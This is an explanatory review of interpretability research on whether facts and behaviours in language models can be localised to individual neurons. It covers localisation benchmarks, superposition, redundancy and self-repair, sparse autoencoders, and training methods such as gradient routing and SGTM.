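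Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different subjects, but their tasks differ in more than subject. In the finance task, the model judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, and in the code task, it judges whether a program has a security flaw. A wrong label on either task is a mistake but hardly a hallucination in the usual sense, and a probe could learn which labels a model tends to get wrong. The difference in tasks could also explain why transfer worked better in the retest, where all three datasets consist of short factual questions.

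### Writing a text into known neurons

Nobody knows which neurons a method should find for hallucination. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) avoided this problem by creating a test with a known answer. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and GPT-2 and Pythia models trained on data from before that year.

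For each sentence, they started from a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1% or 1% of its neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' value vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They then used five methods to look for the trained neurons. Recall is the share of the trained neurons that a method selects.

- Zero-out removes one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts the text.
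- Activations multiplies the size of each neuron's activation by the length of its value vector. This is the H-Neurons score before dividing by the layer's output.
- Integrated gradients is the method behind knowledge neurons.
- Slimming attaches an adjustable switch to every neuron and trains all the switches together. It minimises the error on the text plus an L1 penalty, so that few neurons stay on.
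- Hard Concrete does the same but pushes each switch towards fully on or fully off, because Slimming leaves many of them partly on.

These are the recall figures when the researchers wrote to 0.1% of the neurons and each method selected 0.1% of every layer:

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Slimming | 35.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
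| Zero-out | 14.3% | 16.5% | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8% | 18.0% | 29.3% |
| Activations | 7.5% | 21.6% | 34.0% |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All five methods do far better than chance, but even the best finds only about half of the trained neurons. In GPT-2 XL, Hard Concrete finds about 146 of the 307. Since it selects about as many neurons as the researchers trained, roughly half of its selections are also wrong. If it selects five times as many neurons, recall rises to between 68% and 87% in these three models.

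Chang and colleagues suggest that Slimming and Hard Concrete do best because they evaluate many neurons together. Zero-out tests neurons one at a time, so it would miss redundant ones, such as the six that Shilov and colleagues found for "an".

The test's answer key is imperfect, however. Training may have changed some value vectors that the model doesn't need for the sentence, so a method that misses them hasn't failed. The sentence also contains ordinary phrases such as "the virus that causes", which older neurons probably help to predict. Selecting those neurons counts as an error, even though they contribute to the text. The benchmark therefore measures whether a method can find where something new was written, which is narrower than finding every neuron that matters.

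### Deleting text a model memorised by itself

In a second benchmark, Chang and colleagues used texts that the models had memorised during ordinary training. They collected 505 for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including poems, speeches, software licences, postal addresses and the digits of pi. For each text, they removed the neurons a method had selected and measured how many of the text's tokens the model still predicted correctly. They also measured this on the other memorised texts, which should have stayed intact.

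This table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 0.5% of the neurons in every layer but the lowest:

| Method | GPT-2 XL, chosen text | GPT-2 XL, other texts | Pythia 6.9B, chosen text | Pythia 6.9B, other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zero-out | 46.1 | 4.8 | not tested | not tested |
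| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The methods rank in much the same order as before. Removing the selected neurons damages the chosen text far more than the others, so the neurons are fairly, but not entirely, specific to that text. In the larger Pythia model, removing the neurons selected by the most effective method also lowers the scores of the other memorised texts by an average of nearly 15 points.

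Chang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which Hard Concrete erases more of the chosen text and integrated gradients does less damage to other texts. Part of this trade-off disappears when both methods erase similar amounts of the chosen text. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 0.1% of the neurons with Hard Concrete lowers accuracy by 29.2 points on the chosen text and 3.8 points on the others. Removing 0.5% with integrated gradients lowers it by 32.3 and 4.9 points. In Pythia 2.8B, however, integrated gradients still does less damage to the other texts when the methods erase similar amounts.

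The damage to other texts is uneven. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one postal address also damaged other addresses, and removing those for a poem could damage passages from Shakespeare or the Bible. This could mean the method is imprecise, or that GPT-2 XL uses some of the same neurons for related texts. In the second case, no method could find a set that belongs to one text alone, and the deletion benchmark would penalise a correct selection.

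The neurons for one text are also spread over many layers. When Chang and colleagues removed about 300 neurons from a single layer of GPT-2 XL, the model's recall of the chosen text usually fell much less than when they removed the same number across 47 layers. The exception was the first layer, where removing neurons damaged recall of all the memorised texts.

### Stable rankings can still be wrong

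Instability is a reasonable warning sign in the hallucination retest's bootstrap check, but a stable selection can also be wrong. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested how well several methods rank the parts of a model by importance. They used five models, and in two of them they compared the results with the stability of the rankings.

Their units are rows of weight matrices. Each row produces one number in the output of an attention or feed-forward matrix, so many of the rows don't correspond to neurons in the usual sense. They ranked all the rows of a model by importance, set the lowest-ranked 30% to zero, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. They then removed the highest-ranked 30% from a fresh copy. If the ranking is good, perplexity should rise only a little in the first test and a lot in the second.

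The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, whose perplexity is 10.6 when intact. Stability is the correlation between the rankings from 8 and from 128 sample texts, and a perfect match scores 1.

| Method | Stability | Perplexity without the "least important" 30% | Perplexity without the "most important" 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size × input size (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average output size | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
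| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.4 million |
| Relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.913 | 830 | 8.3 million |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66 | 1.5 million |
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |

LRP assigns credit backwards from the output, layer by layer, much like the relevance patching that Arora and colleagues used. The two most stable rankings are useless here, because removing the rows they rank as unimportant makes the model unusable. The gradient-based rankings are less stable but far better at identifying unimportant rows. In all five models, perplexity stayed below 1,000 for integrated gradients, LRP and their combination, and rose above 48,000 for every other method.

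Eswar and colleagues summarise each method by subtracting the first perplexity from the second, a misleading measure on which LRP is the best in this model. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so guessing evenly among them would give a perplexity of about 128,000, and every figure in the last column is worse than that. A model with a perplexity of eight million is not meaningfully more broken than one with a perplexity of one million, so LRP's lead on this measure is noise. The measure also hides that integrated gradients was much better at finding rows the model can do without.

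To test how much of the success comes from choosing the right layers, Eswar and colleagues removed random rows but took the same number from each layer as LRP had. Perplexity was 459, lower than the 830 for LRP's own rows. In this model, LRP's entire advantage over random removal therefore came from how many rows it took from each layer, and its choice of rows within layers was slightly worse than random. With integrated gradients, the same control gave 1,301, compared with 98 for the method's own rows, so the choice of rows mattered too.

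## Why a fact or task may not fit in a few neurons

Even a perfect selection method would fail if no small set of neurons held the fact. Gemma-2-2B has about 240,000 feed-forward neurons, and Google trained it on roughly two trillion tokens. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, argue from such figures that models hold more facts than they have neurons, so a single neuron must help store several facts. How the facts share neurons determines what an ablation or an edit will damage.

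### Three features in two neurons

One way for features to share neurons is superposition. Each feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is about Ireland") has its own direction in activation space, and there are more of these directions than neurons.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three features, A, B and C. Each feature, when present, produces these activations:

- A: (1, 0)
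- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The three features can be drawn as arrows of equal length, 120° apart. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's arrow and sets negative results to zero. When only B is present, the dot products are −0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C, so the layer detects only B. The table shows the effect of setting one of the neurons to zero.

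| Feature present | Both neurons active | Without neuron 1 | Without neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A = 1 | nothing | A = 1 |
| B | B = 1 | B = 0.75 | B = 0.25, C = 0.25 |
| C | C = 1 | C = 0.75 | B = 0.25, C = 0.25 |

Neuron 1 carries A and part of both B and C, but ablating it would make it look like the neuron for A, because A vanishes while B and C only weaken. Removing neuron 2 leaves A intact but makes B and C indistinguishable to the later layer. B can't be removed on its own, because removing either neuron also affects another feature and removing both deletes all three.

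The arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together. When A and B are both present, their activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), so A and B each read as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, the activations cancel and the layer detects none of them.

Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to pass artificial features through a narrower layer and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarely active, the networks learned arrangements like this one. So ordinary training can produce superposition, and a neuron can respond to several features even when the network represents each one separately. These results don't prove that a large language model stores facts this way. Elhage and colleagues chose the features and how often they occurred, but nobody has a list of the features in Gemma or Llama.

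It also matters which part of the model the narrow layer stands for. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the feed-forward neurons. Two reasons are that superposition everywhere would create too much interference and that the residual stream needs compression more. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position, while each feed-forward layer has 14,336 neurons.

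Even if Linsefors is right, a model could store more facts than it has neurons, because neurons can work in combination. The 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B help distinguish about a hundred sums, but none is specific to one sum, so ablating them would not reveal a neuron for "22".

### How many neurons a feature needs

A method called k-sparse probing measures how widely a model spreads a feature across its neurons. Researchers train a classifier to detect the feature from at most k neurons, then vary k. If one neuron detects French text as well as a hundred do, the feature is concentrated. If accuracy is 65% with one neuron and 95% with twenty, the feature is probably spread out.

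Gurnee and colleagues (2023) used probes to look for more than 100 features in small sets of neurons across seven language models. They found clear examples of features with a dedicated neuron and of features spread across several. Early layers tended to represent features with combinations of neurons, while middle layers had more neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but not for every feature. The number of neurons a feature takes therefore depends on the feature, the layer and the model. The method also only tests whether a feature can be read from the neurons, and a probe may need twenty neurons simply because the researchers' category covers several different things.

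A larger model can use a smaller share of its neurons than a smaller model and still use more neurons in total. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many of their most active neurons 23 models had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss (prediction error) to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These neurons do everything the model needs for that token, including grammar and formatting, so the figures don't measure how many a single fact requires.

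### One pattern with several appearances

Some neurons may only seem to have several meanings. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated things together. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they had misread it. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

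Cammarata calls the usual explanation for a neuron's seemingly unrelated meanings "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns one pattern and then extends it to related ones. For example, a language-model neuron that detected "iy" went on to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron's meanings were unrelated.

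A neuron has two "poles" because its positive and negative activations can have different roles. From early audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*.

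*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), has firmer evidence. It used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active on a passage. This test is easier than it sounds because the comparison was random text. The study also found some neurons that do have unrelated roles.

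Researchers can also miss a concept that a direction does represent. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a model may use concepts people don't recognise. A researcher who has never studied thermodynamics might see no common theme in examples of a direction that tracks entropy.

A neuron can have one clear meaning without being specific to one fact. If a neuron only promotes capital cities, for example, ablating it damages the model's recall of Paris as well as Dublin. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

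One of their examples, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, promotes the name "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Editing the neuron's value vector could therefore change both a fact about computer security and one about the Bible.

### Why removing one neuron may change little

Ablation can understate a neuron's role when another neuron performs the same function. Chen, Cao and colleagues found such pairs in BERT and GPT-2 and called them degenerate knowledge neurons. In biology, "degenerate" describes different parts that can perform the same function. In the simplest case, a fact has several sets of neurons, any one of which is enough to produce the answer.

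In the toy model from the first section, Dublin has a score of 2 without its neuron, and London has a score of 3. Now suppose there are two Dublin neurons and each adds 3:

| Neurons removed | Dublin's score | Dublin's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 99% |
| Either one | 5 | 88% |
| Both | 2 | 27% |

Removing either neuron alone reduces performance by 11 percentage points, but removing both reduces it by 72, far more than the 22 points expected from adding the separate effects. The redundant contributions of the six "an" neurons are a larger example of the same effect.

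The second neuron may contribute nothing until the first is removed. In self-repair, a later part of the model changes its behaviour in response to an ablation. Suppose there is only one Dublin neuron, so Dublin starts with a score of 5 and a probability of 88%. Removing the neuron should lower the score to 2 and the probability to 27%. But if a later layer then adds 2, the score ends at 4 and the probability at 73%. The measured drop is 15 percentage points instead of 61.

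In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often compensated for part of the loss. They also found that some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less after an ablation. These experiments removed whole layers, so they don't show how much a model compensates for the loss of a single neuron.

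Researchers can distinguish self-repair from redundancy by holding all later layers at their activations from the intact run. In the self-repair example, the drop then becomes the full 61 points. With two redundant neurons, the drop stays at 11 points because the second neuron was already contributing before the ablation.

Both mechanisms also lower a neuron's attribution score, and redundancy might explain some of the inconsistent facts.

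### Features instead of neurons

In the example with three features, B is spread over both neurons but lies along a single direction, (−0.5, 0.87). Someone who measured activity along that direction would have a compact unit for B. A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions automatically. It learns a large set of vectors d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates the model's activations h as

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

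where training pushes most of the numbers aᵢ to zero on any given token. With the vectors for A, B and C, the activations (−0.5, 0.87) become (0, 1, 0), and removing B means setting one number to zero.

A behaviour can also be compact in a subspace spanned by several directions. For example, Llama's addition circuit holds the remainders in planes.

Chen and colleagues used ParaRel facts to compare knowledge neurons with features from existing autoencoders for two Gemma-2 models. Removing the features most active for a fact lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85% of its original value, while removing the fact's knowledge neurons lowered it by about 45%. Removing only the most active feature lowered it by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing one neuron.

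The comparison favours features over neurons in two ways. First, the best features came from the residual stream, which contains everything that attention and earlier layers have added, while a neuron is only one contributor to it. This can't fully explain the features' advantage, because features of the feed-forward activations did nearly as well. Second, Chen and colleagues removed a feature by replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction minus that feature, so any reconstruction error counts as an effect of the feature. A fairer measure would subtract the damage caused by a reconstruction that keeps every feature.

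They also tested whether features help to erase facts. They taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's Social Security number, with six wordings each. For the neuron method, they set the value vectors of the selected neurons to zero. Their own method, FeatureEdit, uses each feature's vector to find individual weights within the value vectors and sets only those to zero. These are approximate results:

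| Measure | FeatureEdit | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Original question now wrong | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Rewordings now wrong | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated questions answered correctly | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.1 | 0.3 |

FeatureEdit did much better on rewordings and also did less damage elsewhere. But after the neuron edit, the model still answered about 75% of the reworded private questions and only 20% of the unrelated ones, so the edit damaged other facts more than the ones it was meant to erase. This baseline seems to have failed badly and is probably not typical of neuron edits. The models had also learned the private facts in a short round of fine-tuning, and facts from pre-training may be stored differently.

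Features don't have a clear advantage over neurons on every task. Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits for agreement that were about as small and faithful as feature circuits. In Li and Subramani's experiments, features recurred across examples only somewhat more often than neurons did.

### Problems with learned features

An autoencoder's reconstruction always loses something, and a fact could depend on the part that is lost. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with a leading autoencoder's reconstruction typically makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed in a reply but cautioned that converting prediction error into computing power is difficult.

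The features also depend on how many the researchers set the autoencoder to learn. With a larger autoencoder, one feature for capital cities might split into separate features for European and Asian capitals. Chen and colleagues saw this kind of splitting when they compared autoencoders of four sizes, the largest with eight times as many features as the smallest. The features stayed in the same regions of the model but became finer-grained. The number of features a fact seems to depend on is therefore partly a result of the autoencoder's size.

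Chen and colleagues compared their autoencoder's features with random directions and two older statistical methods. Ablating the autoencoder's features in Gemma-2-9B had about 1.3 times the effect of the best alternative. But autoencoders with largely random directions, a stricter baseline, have matched fully trained ones on several common tests of interpretability, probing and editing. Autoencoders can also score well on a transformer with random weights, which has learned no facts. So a feature that someone can describe is not necessarily one the model learned to use.

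### Training a model to localise

Ordinary training may favour small groups of neurons for some behaviours. Shilov and colleagues speculate that reserving neurons for one function uses up capacity, but is worthwhile for frequent computations that need an exact answer, such as closing a bracket. Most individual facts come up far less often. This would explain why their search found so many groups for common phrases and so few for recalling facts. However, they did not test the idea, and their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily.

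Researchers can also train models so that tasks fit in smaller circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a team at OpenAI trained small models in which almost all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed as much of the model as they could while preserving its performance on simple programming tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right quotation mark. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

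The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. The team also had trouble keeping the circuits understandable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas Llama-3.1-8B has eight billion weights.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the model dense and controls which part of it learns a given subject. The researchers reserve part of the model for a subject, such as biology. When a training text is about biology, they block its gradients from changing the rest of the model, so the reserved part learns most of the subject. Deleting that part after training should remove the knowledge.

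This could be more thorough than removing knowledge from a finished model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a 2025 successor to gradient routing, keeps what a model learns from biology texts more strictly within the reserved weights. Its developers trained a model on English Wikipedia, deleted those weights, and compared the result with a model trained on Wikipedia without the articles labelled as biology. When some labels were wrong, SGTM gave a better balance between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge. A model trained on filtered data still learns from unlabelled biology texts, whereas with SGTM much of that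 knowledge seems to end up in the reserved weights. Relearning biology took the SGTM model seven times as many training steps as it took a model treated with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

SGTM makes learning the other subjects somewhat less efficient, because part of the model is set aside and some gradients go unused. Developers also have to choose the subject before training begins, which is practical for a field like biology but hardly for each of the millions of facts that someone might later want to edit.
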